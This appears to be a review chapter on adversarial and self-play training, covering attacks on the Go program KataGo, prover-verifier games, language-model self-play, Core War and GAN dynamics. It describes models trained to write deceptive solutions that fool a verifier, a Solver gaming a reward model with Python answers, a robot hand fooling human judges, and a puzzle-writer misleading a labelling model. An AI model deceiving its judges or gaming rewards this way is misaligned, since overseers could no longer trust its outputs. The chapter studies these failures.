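Wang and colleagues reply that they had switched off the options for human-style play, and that KataGo had trained on these rules. Its network receives the rules as part of its input. KataGo's developer, David Wu, estimated that games under these rules made up a few per cent of the training data, or perhaps 10–20% counting rule sets with only minor differences.

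The network's predictions support this reply. After its final move in each of 250 games, the network estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%, but it won only three. It predicted an average lead of 134.5 points when it was one move from losing by 86. The adversary's small network predicted the results almost perfectly, so a network could judge these positions.

The scoring rule made the mistake lose the game, but KataGo's network still misjudged positions under rules it had trained on. The attack is a poor test of KataGo at full strength because it stopped working once KataGo had at least 32 visits per move.

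The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing while it still had legal moves outside its own secure territory. The passing adversary lost all 1,000 games against this version. But the patch created a new weakness, because KataGo could no longer pass when it needed to in a seki, a standoff in which whichever player moves first loses stones. One adversary trained against the patched version learned to set up these standoffs, but it lost to the unpatched version.

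### Capturing a circular group

The longer training run used the patched KataGo and produced a more serious attack, which researchers call a cyclic attack. In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by filling all its liberties, the empty points next to the group. The adversary builds a small group that looks doomed, and KataGo surrounds it with a chain of stones that loops round and connects to itself. The adversary then slowly surrounds the loop and captures it.

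In one game, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning passed 90% before move 10. The adversary started its small group at move 20 and began surrounding the loop at move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved its stones with moves that even a player with a few months' experience might have found. In these games, KataGo's estimate typically stayed above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before it.

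The table shows how often the adversary, using 600 visits per move, beat KataGo without the patch.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The figures for the largest budgets come from only 50 games each, so they could easily be off by 10 points. At 10 million visits, each move takes more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware, which is far too slow for practical use.

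The adversary is no stronger than a novice. A member of the research team who was new to Go beat it, and it ranked around 17 kyu, a beginner's grade, on a public server where it played over 2,300 games. The adversary beats KataGo and KataGo beats professionals, but professionals would easily beat the adversary. This cycle shows that the adversary wins by exploiting a specific weakness in KataGo. Ordinary rating systems assume that such cycles don't occur, so KataGo's rating didn't indicate that this one was possible.

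### What more search can fix

To see how search helps, the team's Go expert took ten lost games and found the last position in each from which KataGo could still have won. KataGo chose a losing move in all ten positions with the original 1,600 visits, but a winning move in eight of them with 500,000 visits. This comparison is fairer than win rates alone, because more search also makes KataGo's moves match the adversary's predictions less often.

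Adversaries trained against more search, however, set deeper traps. Against KataGo with 1,600 visits, the capture came an average of 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to save itself. Against KataGo with 10 million visits, an adversary trained against larger search budgets made the capture an average of 8.4 moves after that point. The researchers also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits and gave it a billion visits to find the right move, but it chose a losing move in all five.

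### Other programs and a human attacker

The adversary had trained only against KataGo, and its search still modeled the opponent as KataGo. Even so, it won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat such programs.

Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot then available on the KGS Go server, a version of KataGo with no connection to the team. He also won after giving it nine free stones at the start. A professional with that advantage would be almost certain to beat any opponent. Other people have since used cyclic attacks against several programs, including ELF OpenGo and FineArt. A person can learn the strategy, so it doesn't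 depend on an exact sequence of moves that happens to confuse one network.

### What changes inside the network

Wang and colleagues compared pairs of positions that differed by as little as one stone. KataGo's group formed a complete loop in one position and a broken loop in the other, but the break barely affected the state of the game. In layer 26 of the network, a few of the 256 feature maps differed strongly between the two positions, while earlier layers showed no comparable pattern.

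The same maps stood out when the researchers gave one position to both the original KataGo and a later version trained on cyclic positions. They did not stand out when the researchers moved a stone in an already broken loop, so they seem to respond specifically to loops. The researchers acknowledge that the maps may only reflect an error that arises earlier in the network. A stronger test would be to change the maps directly and check whether KataGo then judges the group correctly.

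Wu has proposed that the error comes from how the network counts a group's liberties. In his view, it passes information along the chain of connected stones, and when the chain forms a loop, it can't detect that it has returned to a point it already counted. It then counts the same liberties several times and treats the group as very safe. The measurements are compatible with this explanation but don't test it.

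### Training on known attacks

Since December 2022, KataGo's training has included games that start from positions with a cyclic attack under way. Wu selected the first positions by hand, and only 0.08% of training games started from them. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against KataGo playing with just 32 visits.

Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary against the defended networks for another 1,155 processor-days. Its win rate recovered to 47% at 4,096 visits, and it still used a circular group. The researchers estimate from a rough extrapolation that reaching 90% would take about 10,000 processor-days. The original adversary had reached 94% against the undefended network after 1,206 processor-days, so the defence greatly increased the computation needed for the attack.

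Tseng and colleagues, whose team overlaps with Wang's, attacked later networks that had received more than twice as much of this training. One adversary won 65% of games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits. In February 2024, Wu added positions from that attack to KataGo's training data. Another adversary, which made KataGo form a larger, oblong loop, then won 56% of games against the May 2024 network at 65,536 visits.

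*Beyond the Board* (2024), a summary from the research institute FAR.AI, describes another attack, the "gift attack", which needs no loop. KataGo makes a needless move that lets the adversary capture two stones, and then needs to recapture one stone. Go forbids moves that repeat an earlier board position, and the adversary arranges the board so that this rule blocks the recapture, which brings one of the adversary's dead groups back to life. The network's input marks the moves this rule forbids, so KataGo had the information it needed. The gift attack won 91% of games against KataGo at 512 visits but was much less effective against large search budgets.

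### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Training on a fixed set of positions may protect only against those positions. Tseng and colleagues therefore ran nine rounds in which they trained KataGo until it stopped improving against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the new KataGo. Games against the frozen adversary made up 18% of KataGo's training, and the rest was ordinary self-play.

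With at least 16 visits, KataGo usually beat every earlier adversary. But the last adversary, trained after KataGo's final round, won 42% of games even when KataGo used 65,536 visits. The defence also weakened KataGo's ordinary play. With 4,096 visits each, the original program won 66% of games against the final defended version.

In a separate test, the researchers started from an early version of the original adversary that had not yet learned the cyclic attack. It had never played any of the networks from the earlier rounds, so it was close to a fresh adversary. After further training, it learned its own cyclic attack and won 81% of games at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096. The nine rounds therefore made KataGo harder to beat when it searched deeply.

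The successful loops differed in size, position and the stones inside them. These differences hardly matter to a person, because the defence is always to capture the small group inside the loop before the opponent captures the loop. KataGo seems to have learned to handle the variants it trained on without learning this general rule. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, Wu doubted that people should give much weight to which variant a particular adversary happens to find.

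Tseng and colleagues still hope that training on enough different attacks could work, because defending against any single attack took little computation. Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computation as training KataGo to resist them, so a faster way of finding attacks would allow many more rounds.

### Replacing the network's architecture

KataGo's network was convolutional, so each layer mainly combined information from nearby points on the board. Wu suggested that such a network might learn to judge groups by a local method that fails on large ones. A reader of *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* also asked whether convolutions caused the weakness, since all the vulnerable programs seemed to use them.

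Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program entirely on its own games, using a vision transformer, which can directly relate any part of the board to any other. They estimate that it plays at the level of top humans when it searches with 32,768 visits per move, and it won two of three games against professionals. An adversary trained further against it won 78% of games when the program searched with 65,536 visits, again with a cyclic attack. The original adversary, trained only against KataGo, won 2.5% of games when the program searched with 512 visits.

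The table lists the attacks on defended programs. The last column compares the adversary's total training, including any earlier training it built on, with that of the program it attacked.

| Defended program | Attack | Program's visits | Adversary's win rate | Relative training cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
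| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic, last adversary | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic, separate adversary | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

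The May 2024 network faced a different adversary from its predecessor, so the higher win rates against it don't mean that it was weaker. The attack on the transformer shows that convolutions aren't necessary for the weakness. It doesn't show that such programs can be attacked with little compute, because the adversary took more compute to train than the transformer did.

Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely remaining cause. An agent that only plays copies of itself may never need to judge a large loop correctly, because its copies never attack one. They suggest training against a varied pool of opponents, among other remedies, but did not test this. A much larger transformer or another architecture might also do better. Tseng and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which a hybrid of a transformer and a convolutional network was less vulnerable to cyclic positions than a convolutional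 network of similar size, though still vulnerable.

### KataGo since 2024

AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* reports that KataGo has released a major new network based on transformers, and that it misreads complicated fights less often. AI Sensei sells Go analysis that uses the new network, and its announcement doesn't mention cyclic attacks. The earlier transformer's losses give reason to doubt that the architecture alone removes the weakness, but KataGo's version is a different network with different training. The newest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, so their results don't settle how well the current one would resist such attacks.

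*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) contrasts the compute-intensive KataGo attack with MADRID, a method that looks for such weaknesses without training an adversary. MADRID searches directly for game situations in which an agent plays badly, and can be applied to agents of any design.

A position that an agent misplays is weaker evidence of an exploitable weakness than an adversary that beats it, because the agent might never let an opponent reach that position. Wang and colleagues built one such position by hand. Black can force a win from it by following a simple rule, but Black lost 40% of the time when KataGo played both sides. The cyclic adversary, by contrast, had to reach its winning positions through legal play from an empty board.

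## Language models trained against each other

There is no rule for deciding whether a written explanation is clear or an answer is helpful, as there is for deciding who won a game of Go. Researchers who train language models against each other therefore either use another model as the judge or choose tasks with a definite outcome, such as simple games. Both approaches have produced unplanned behaviour. In one experiment, a model answered most questions with computer code because the judge scored code highly. In another, the models playing a game stopped reasoning altogether.

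### Correct answers that people couldn't follow

Language models usually solve maths problems better if they first write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school maths problems and rewarded it only for correct final answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each question in several ways, and became largely unintelligible late in training. The researchers then gave people 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), reports that people made nearly twice as many errors on these heavily optimised solutions as on less optimised ones.

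The researchers used a prover-verifier game to keep the solutions readable. A large model (the prover) writes solutions, and a much smaller one (the verifier) scores how likely each is to be correct. The verifier in the main experiment used about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining computation. The prover is instructed to be either helpful or sneaky. It earns reward for solutions that the verifier scores highly, provided they are correct in the helpful role or incorrect in the sneaky role.

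Ideally, the verifier would accept the helpful prover's correct solutions and reject every incorrect solution that a prover of the same kind could write. Kirchner and colleagues proved that such a verifier and prover exist exactly when the game has an equilibrium in which the verifier commits to a strategy first and the prover plays its best response. The proof assumes that provers can compute any function, and it doesn't guarantee that training will find the equilibrium.

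In each round of training, the researchers first train the verifier to rank correct solutions above incorrect ones, using solutions from the original prover and from the provers of earlier rounds. They then train the prover against that verifier by reinforcement learning. Both models start each round from their original parameters, so only the verifier's training data carries over.

Write $V'$ for the verifier's score of a solution minus the average score of a batch of solutions to the same problem. The prover's reward is

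$$R = \begin{cases} V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and the solution suits the role} \\ -V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and it doesn't} \\ -1 & \text{if } V' \le 0. \end{cases}$$

The helpful prover is meant to write correct solutions and the sneaky prover wrong ones. If the verifier scores a helpful prover's solution 0.5 above average, the prover earns 0.5 for a correct solution and −0.5 for a wrong one. But a correct solution with a below-average score earns −1. The prover is therefore penalized more for an unconvincing right answer than for a mildly convincing wrong one, which pushes it towards solutions the small verifier can follow.

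### What happened to the solutions

The sneaky prover's mistakes became much harder to spot. One early solution to a problem about selling lemonade discussed the meaning of the word "lemonade" and the relatives of women who sell it. In round 3, one problem was about two flatmates splitting the cost of painting 1,150 square feet, with paint at $50 a gallon and 400 square feet to the gallon. The sneaky solution gave 1,150/400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so it rounded up to four gallons instead of three. Every other step was right, but the error raised each flatmate's share from $75 to $100.

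The verifiers also became harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues froze them and trained separate provers only to deceive them, much as Abadi and Andersen had tested their ciphers with new eavesdroppers. Once a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's computation had trained beyond the initial round, no attack on it succeeded within 8,000 training steps. Against verifiers with a thousandth of the prover's computation, two of the three types of attack kept succeeding until round 4. These provers started from a pretrained model and had limited training, so a longer attack might still have found a weakness.

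In the main test of readability, 75 people judged solutions. The researchers excluded four people who did no better than chance and analysed 15,983 judgements. Over the rounds, people became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, they judged these solutions about as well as the original model's, although the helpful prover solved substantially more problems. Kirchner and colleagues were surprised that training against a small model also made solutions easier for people to judge.

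People also seemed to get worse at catching the sneaky prover's errors, but this evidence is weak. It comes from a pilot in which ten people judged the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results.

The method made solutions easier to read but, according to OpenAI's summary, achieved half the accuracy gain of training for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax, and suggest that it arises partly because the model has to use the same text to solve the problem and explain the solution. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) separates these tasks. A solver is trained only for correctness, and a translator turns its solution into a form that the verifier can check. The paper reports stable training with no legibility tax.

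### A shortcut for the verifier

Helpful solutions were mostly correct and sneaky ones mostly wrong, so a verifier could predict correctness by recognising the style of each role, without checking the maths. This resembles label leaking in image classifiers.

To measure the risk, Kirchner and colleagues trained a very small network to tell which role had written a solution. It could do this almost perfectly by the end of the first round but did little better than chance in the last round, so the shortcut had largely disappeared.

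A different reward gave the prover the verifier's score if the solution suited the prover's role and a fixed penalty of −2 otherwise, however convincing the solution was. Under this reward, the two styles remained easy to distinguish throughout, and the number of steps the sneaky prover needed to fool the verifier didn't rise consistently from round to round. The researchers suspect that the verifier was learning style instead of correctness, though poorly tuned settings may also have contributed.

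The verifier's size also mattered. When the verifier had only a ten-thousandth of the prover's computation, training became unstable. In one solution to a question about a family's ages, the prover repeatedly wrote that it would introduce "useful notations" and ended with a sum in dollars. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust over the rounds, and the provers trained with it were accurate, but their solutions were hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself, but they again couldn't rule out poor settings as the cause.

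### One model that set and answered its own tasks

Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, used a single model to write tasks and answer them. As the Challenger, the model writes a query $q$. As the Solver, it writes $G$ answers $a_1, \ldots, a_G$. A separate reward model, trained to predict which answers people would prefer, gives each answer a score $R(q, a_j)$. The average

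$$V(q) = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} R(q, a_j)$$

measures how well the Solver did. Training reinforces answers that score above this average, and the Challenger receives $-V(q)$, so it earns more for queries that the Solver answers badly. A penalty for moving too far from the original model discourages the Challenger from writing meaningless strings.

In some experiments, the game still degenerated into what Kuba and colleagues call "adversarial nonsense". With a reward model from the OpenAssistant project, the Solver often learned to answer most queries in Python, even when code was clearly no help. The Challenger was rewarded for finding queries on which these answers scored badly, but its reward came from the same flawed model, so it gained nothing by exposing answers that scored well yet were useless to people.

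The remedy was a second score. The original, untrained model rated each query and answer on seven yes-or-no criteria, such as whether the instruction was clear and whether the answer was useful. Kuba and colleagues added this rating to the Solver's reward and its average $V_Q(q)$ to the Challenger's, which became

$$-V(q) + V_Q(q).$$

Both players now gained from sensible exchanges, so the game was no longer zero-sum. The researchers report that training could then continue more or less indefinitely.

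But the researchers didn't count the Python answers before and after the change. They also used a different and more reliable reward model, Skywork, for their published results, so those results show whether the extra score improves training in general but not how well it cures this fault. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which has about three billion parameters, and used GPT-4o to compare its answers with those of the original model. A model no better than the original would win about a third of the time, with the rest split between ties and losses.

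| Training | Win rate from the original model | Win rate from a model already trained on existing data |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on existing data | 40.9% | 40.9% (starting point) |
| Self-play without the extra score | 40.1% | 40.0% |
| Self-play with the extra score | 40.6% | 43.1% |

The extra score made little difference when self-play started from the original model, but more when the model had already trained on existing data. In the second case, the win rate on a set of open-ended conversational questions rose from 28.7% to 46.3%, but results on typical chatbot queries got worse. Kuba and colleagues attribute the decline to the Challenger's tendency to produce orderly, structured questions.

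The Challenger's tasks also became less realistic. One published query from after 500 iterations was about how Montessori classrooms differ from traditional ones. Another, from after 1,000, was a request for a submarine that could dive to 100 metres using only a 12-litre scuba tank. The Solver replied that this was probably impossible but offered a design anyway. Like the hostile level designer that walled off the goal, the Challenger can earn reward from impossible tasks, although the quality score partly offsets this.

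Other systems reward the Challenger for asking questions of suitable difficulty rather than for making the Solver fail. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) describes one such system, SPICE, in which the Challenger earns reward for questions that produce a chosen amount of variation in the Solver's answers. The Solver's reward is tied to a source text, which gives the game a reference outside the two players.

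### Fixed opponents and self-play

Training on games with fixed rules doesn't require a reward model. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models on noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker (a miniature form of poker) and a simple negotiation game. A single model played both sides, wrote out its reasoning before each move, and received a reward only at the end.

The researchers also trained copies against opponents that didn't learn. Training against random moves led to collapse. Copies trained against fixed language models improved somewhat at first, then levelled off. The table compares self-play with training against one of these fixed models, Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite.

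| Training step | Win rate against Gemini after training against it | Win rate in self-play against a version 16 steps older |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.0% | 52.3% |
| 128 | 37.5% | 51.7% |
| 384 | 62.5% | 50.9% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the copy trained against Gemini learned to exploit it instead of learning to reason better. The win rates alone can't establish this, because a player that reasoned better would also win more often. A win rate near 50% against a recent version of itself also doesn't show that a model is still improving through self-play. Separate reasoning tests provide better evidence, because copies trained against fixed opponents improved less on them. This fits the researchers' explanation, but the same result could occur if an opponent had become too easy.

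A model's win rate can depend heavily on its opponent. Liu and colleagues trained one specialist model for each of the three games, then had them play a dice game that none had trained on. The negotiation specialist won 98.6% of its games against Gemini-2.0-Flash but only 1.1% against the other two specialists.

### Gains on reasoning tests

Self-play improved the model's average score on eight maths and general reasoning benchmarks, none of which appeared in training. The researchers compared self-play with training the model to imitate 25,000 winning games played by a larger model.

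| Model | Before training | After imitating games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0% | 39.7% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5% | 46.1% | 49.6% |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8% | 27.0% | 33.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9% | 25.0% | 25.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4% | 58.3% | 61.8% |

Only base models, which haven't yet been trained to follow instructions, made large gains. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had received that training, gained 2.0 points, and the DeepSeek model, which had already trained on reasoning tasks, gained 1.4. Self-play may therefore partly supply skills that other training usually provides. The game results also suggest this. Across six games against Gemini-2.0-Flash, a base model's average rose from 18.7% to 59.5% after self-play on all three training games, close to the 57.6% of an ordinary instruction-tuned model.

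Some base models improve even when their rewards are random, because training strengthens useful habits they already have. Liu and colleagues argue that this effect can't fully explain their results, since training against random opponents didn't help and training against fixed ones helped less than self-play.

The researchers used GPT-4.1 to look for types of reasoning in 290 games and 46,792 maths solutions, to see what might have transferred from games to maths. Late in training, the model worked case by case in 72% of games and 71% of maths solutions. It calculated expected values in 78% of games but only 28% of maths solutions, where such calculations are less often useful. These figures are compatible with transfer, but they don't show that the shared habits caused the higher scores.

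### Players that stopped reasoning

The clearest unintended result in the experiment came from self-play itself. The two sides of a game often have unequal chances. In noughts and crosses, for instance, the first player has an advantage, so a win by that player is weaker evidence of good play. Liu and colleagues corrected for this by keeping a running average $b$ of the results for each game and role. After a game with result $R$, they update the average and compute the training signal $A$:

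$$b \leftarrow \alpha b + (1-\alpha)R, \qquad A = R - b.$$

The constant $\alpha$, set to 0.95, makes the average change slowly. If the first player averages 0.4, a win worth 1 gives a signal of 0.6 and a loss worth −1 gives −1.4.

Without this correction, the model gradually stopped reasoning before it moved. Its responses shrank from about 2,000 characters to bare answers such as "bet", and its maths score fell from 35% to 12% at around step 150. With the correction, responses stayed between about 1,300 and 1,500 characters and the scores kept improving. The researchers call the failure "thinking collapse" and attribute it to noisy gradients that pushed the model towards a degenerate solution.

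Competition may have done little to prevent the decline because the reward is relative. When the same model plays both sides and both stop reasoning, one side still wins whenever the other loses, so the average reward doesn't fall. The hide-and-seek agents' rewards could fail to show progress for the same reason. Tests outside the game revealed the language models' decline.

### Programs that fought for a computer's memory

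The experiments above changed the models' parameters through training. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether competition can produce stronger strategies when the language model's parameters stay fixed. GPT-4.1 mini wrote and modified programs for Core War, a programming game from 1984, and competition determined which ones were kept.

Programs in Core War, called warriors, share the memory of a simulated computer. Memory doesn't separate instructions from data, so a warrior can overwrite an opponent's code with an instruction that stops it. With $N$ warriors and $T$ time steps, the surviving warriors split $N/T$ points at each step. If one of two warriors crashes halfway through, it scores 0.5 and the other scores 1.5.

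In each round, the researchers evolved a new warrior to beat the champions of earlier rounds. The language model repeatedly modified existing warriors, and the system kept the best one for each combination of memory use and number of parallel processes started. The search was considerably less effective when the system kept only one overall winner.

A single round against a fixed opponent produced specialists. The researchers evolved a separate warrior against each of 294 human-written warriors. Together, the evolved warriors beat or tied with 96.3% of the human-written ones, but each beat or tied with only 27.9% on average. Programs that the language model wrote without evolution beat 1.7% on average.

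The researchers then ran the method for several rounds from 96 different starting warriors and tested the champions on 317 human-written programs that the champions hadn't trained against. On average, champions from later rounds beat or tied with a larger share of these programs. Competing against up to ten earlier champions, instead of only the latest one, reduced the number of rock-paper-scissors cycles by 77%.

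Strategies from separate runs also became more alike. Kumar and colleagues described each warrior's behaviour by its list of scores against the human-written programs, and the lists from different runs grew more similar. But numerical summaries of the programs' text stayed about as varied as before, so different code was producing similar behaviour. The researchers compare this to the separate evolution of eyes in mammals and insects.

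The effect is weak and appears only when many runs are combined. According to the researchers' fitted curve, full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds. Within a single run, later champions were bound to change less because each new opponent makes up a smaller share of the competition, but that doesn't explain why separate runs became alike. The same language model made all the changes, so its habits could have contributed, although the code remained varied, which is evidence against this. Repeating the experiment with another model, or with random changes, would help separate the model's influence from that of competition.

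### Applying the results to frontier models

None of these experiments trained a model close to the most capable ones available today. Language Self-Play used a model with three billion parameters, and SPIRAL used models with four to eight billion. Kirchner and colleagues used larger models from the GPT-4 family, but only on grade-school maths with known answers.

SPIRAL's benefits are the least likely to carry over to frontier models. The gain was smallest in the model that already reasoned best, and frontier models have had far more training in reasoning. Harder games might still help, but Liu and colleagues used only simple ones, so they didn't test this. In Core War, preliminary trials with larger models brought no significant improvement, though the researchers measured convergence between runs only with GPT-4.1 mini.

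The failures depend less obviously on model size. A more capable Solver doesn't make a reward model more accurate, and may be better at finding answers that exploit it. Thinking collapse came from how the training signal was calculated, which a larger model wouldn't correct by itself. In prover-verifier games, the gap between the two models mattered, so a stronger prover may need a stronger verifier too. Kirchner and colleagues varied this gap only by changing the verifier, and their method still needs problems with known answers. It isn't known whether readability learned on such problems would extend to work that nobody can yet check.

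## Why opposed objectives produce these solutions

The eight cases involve very different networks and tasks, but a few causes account for most of the unplanned solutions. In the table, "gap" means the part of the setup that failed to capture what the designers wanted. It can be the objective, the environment, an adversary weaker than the best possible one, or an incentive that two components share.

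| Case | Who opposed whom | What the designers specified | What training found | Gap | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | Alice and Bob against Eve | Bob can read the message and Eve can only guess | Ciphers that leak | Adversary | New Eves, and a network readable as a formula |
| CycleGAN | Two generators against two discriminators | Realistic translations that convert back to the original | Photographs hidden in maps | Objective, shared incentive | Restored details that the map didn't visibly contain |
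| Image generators | Generator against discriminator | Images that pass as real | Low variety, droplets, details stuck to pixels | Adversary | Duplicate counts, feature maps, shifted inputs |
| Image classifiers | Classifier against a one-step attack | Correct labels on attacked images | Gradients that misdirect the attack | Adversary | Multi-step attacks |
| Hide-and-seek | Hiders against seekers | Stay hidden, or find the hiders | Box surfing, ramps pushed through walls | Environment | Watching the agents |
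| PAIRED | Level designer and antagonist against protagonist | A large difference between the two players' scores | Unequal forces on the two players | Shared incentive | The forces themselves |
| Go | KataGo against its own copies | Win | Misjudged circular groups | Adversary | A new adversary trained against the frozen program |
| Language models | Challenger against Solver, or a model against itself | High scores from a judge, or wins | Python answers, moves without reasoning | Objective, training signal | Reading the output, tests outside the game |

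Some of these classifications are debatable. For instance, the droplets in StyleGAN's images also depended on the network's architecture. But none of the eight problems was revealed by a poor score on the training objective.

### Many solutions with the same score

An objective doesn't distinguish between solutions with the same score. Abadi and Andersen's objective has many equally good optima, because Alice can XOR the message bits with the key bits in any order. A 16-bit message allows $16!$ pairings, or about 21 trillion, and the design of the networks made them all equally likely.

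All 21 trillion are one-time pads, so it makes no difference which one training finds. Problems arise when designers would reject some of the solutions that score well. CycleGAN's cycle loss is equally low whether a map stores the details of a photograph visibly or in faint noise. StyleGAN2's objective did not favor fur that moved with the animal over fur fixed to the pixel grid.

The starting parameters can determine which solution training reaches. Dharna and colleagues describe an example from Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and craft tools. A player who clicked on a recipe and closed the inventory at the right moment could make an item appear without crafting it. The item was useless, but the reward function counted it. An agent first trained on a wide range of human play learned this trick, while another first trained only on the opening minutes of human games did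 not. The researchers suggested that the second agent had a stronger initial tendency to craft items properly.

Designers can also exclude solutions without realising it. Simulations of walking robots usually end the trial when the robot's torso drops too low, which saves computation. When Batra and colleagues removed this rule and searched for varied ways of moving, a humanoid robot fell over and slid along on its hips, with its feet hardly touching the ground.

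The collapsed image classifiers may also be an example of this, if Pan is right that they gradually lost robustness because the training loss did not prevent it.

### What the adversary can detect

An adversary can penalise a flaw only if the flaw affects the adversary's input, the adversary's task rewards using that information, and the adversary has learned to use it. The remedy depends on which condition is not met.

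StyleGAN2's discriminator received only still images, which don't show whether hair moves with a face. CryptoNet's first Eve had a task that didn't reward it for detecting that two message bits were equal. The adversary in the text experiment had a suitable input and task, but had not learned to use every clue. Arora and colleagues' theorem shows that a discriminator may also be too small to learn to distinguish generated data from real data.

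CycleGAN is harder to classify. Its discriminator received every pixel of the generated map, including the faint texture that real maps lacked, so it could in principle have learned to reject maps with that texture. Chu and colleagues didn't investigate why it failed to do so.

Human judges have the same kind of limit. In an experiment that Dharna and colleagues describe, people watched short clips of a simulated robot hand and chose the clip in which it came closer to grasping an object. The camera showed the scene from only one angle, so the robot learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that helped people judge depth.

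More input doesn't always make a better judge, however. In ACES, a system for producing varied programming puzzles, one language model wrote puzzles and another labelled the skills each puzzle required. In one test, the first model began adding comments that claimed the puzzle needed advanced skills, even when the code was simple, and the second model repeated the claims. The developers solved the problem by giving the second model only the code, without the comments.

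### Two learners that chase each other

Even an adversary that can detect every flaw may not lead training to the equilibrium, because both sides keep moving. A game with only two numbers shows why. The payoff is

$$f(x, y) = xy.$$

One player controls $x$ and tries to lower the payoff, while the other controls $y$ and tries to raise it. The only equilibrium is $(0, 0)$, since at any other point at least one player can gain by moving. The payoff changes at rate $y$ as $x$ increases, and at rate $x$ as $y$ increases. If both players update at the same time with a step size of 0.1, then

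$$x_{t+1} = x_t - 0.1\,y_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + 0.1\,x_t.$$

Starting from $(1, 0)$, the next three points are $(1, 0.1)$, $(0.99, 0.2)$ and $(0.97, 0.299)$. The $x$ player is approaching 0, but the $y$ player is moving away from it. Squaring and adding the two updates gives

$$x_{t+1}^2 + y_{t+1}^2 = 1.01\,(x_t^2 + y_t^2),$$

because the terms containing $x_t y_t$ cancel out. The distance from the equilibrium is the square root of this sum, so it grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1.01}$, or about 0.5%, at every step. After 100 steps it is $1.01^{50} \approx 1.64$ times its original value, and the point has circled the equilibrium about one and a half times. Each player has moved in the direction that improves its own payoff at every step, yet both are further from the solution.

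Smaller steps slow the spiral without reversing it. With a step size of 0.05, 200 steps cover the same amount of training, and the distance grows by a factor of 1.28. In the limit of infinitely small steps, the point moves in a circle. Taking turns also helps: if the $y$ player responds to the new value of $x$ instead of the old one, the distance stays between about 0.98 and 1.03, but the point still circles and never reaches $(0, 0)$.

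The same thing happens in a very simple GAN that *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) uses to study training. Every real data point is 0. The generator has one parameter, $\theta$, and always outputs $\theta$. The discriminator also has one parameter, $\psi$, and gives an input $x$ the score $\psi x$. With a linear loss, the objective is $\psi\theta$, the same as in the game above.

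While the generator's output is on one side of 0, the discriminator learns a steeper and steeper slope that pushes the output towards 0. The slope is steepest when the output reaches 0, so it pushes the output past 0. The discriminator then has to reverse its slope, and the process repeats.

Mescheder and colleagues proved that simultaneous updates move this GAN further from its equilibrium at every step, whatever the learning rate. The original GAN loss has the same problem, though at a learning rate of 0.1 the distance grows by only about 0.125% per step near the equilibrium. They found that with alternating updates, the parameters moved in stable cycles. Giving the discriminator a fixed number of extra updates for each generator update didn't make the system converge either. An adversary with a slight advantage in training, such as Abadi and Andersen's Eve, can still be part of a cycle.

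The cycling isn't inevitable. Mescheder and colleagues showed that training converges near the equilibrium if the discriminator also receives a penalty for having a steep slope at the real data. In the two-number game, this means subtracting a term such as $y^2/2$ from the $y$ player's payoff, which changes its update to

$$y_{t+1} = y_t + 0.1\,(x_t - y_t).$$

From the same starting point, the distance after 100 steps is less than 0.01. Without the penalty, nothing flattens the discriminator's slope, even when the generator's output is perfect.

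It is unclear how far this carries over to full-sized GANs. Earlier work proved that ordinary GAN training converges near the equilibrium if the data are spread smoothly through the whole space of possible inputs. Photographs probably aren't spread this way, because nearly every random arrangement of pixels looks like noise. The best link to a real case is data that form a ring of narrow Gaussian clusters. On this type of data, Metz and colleagues' generator kept moving from cluster to cluster, and Mescheder found in 2017 that training was close to the condition that produces endless cycles.

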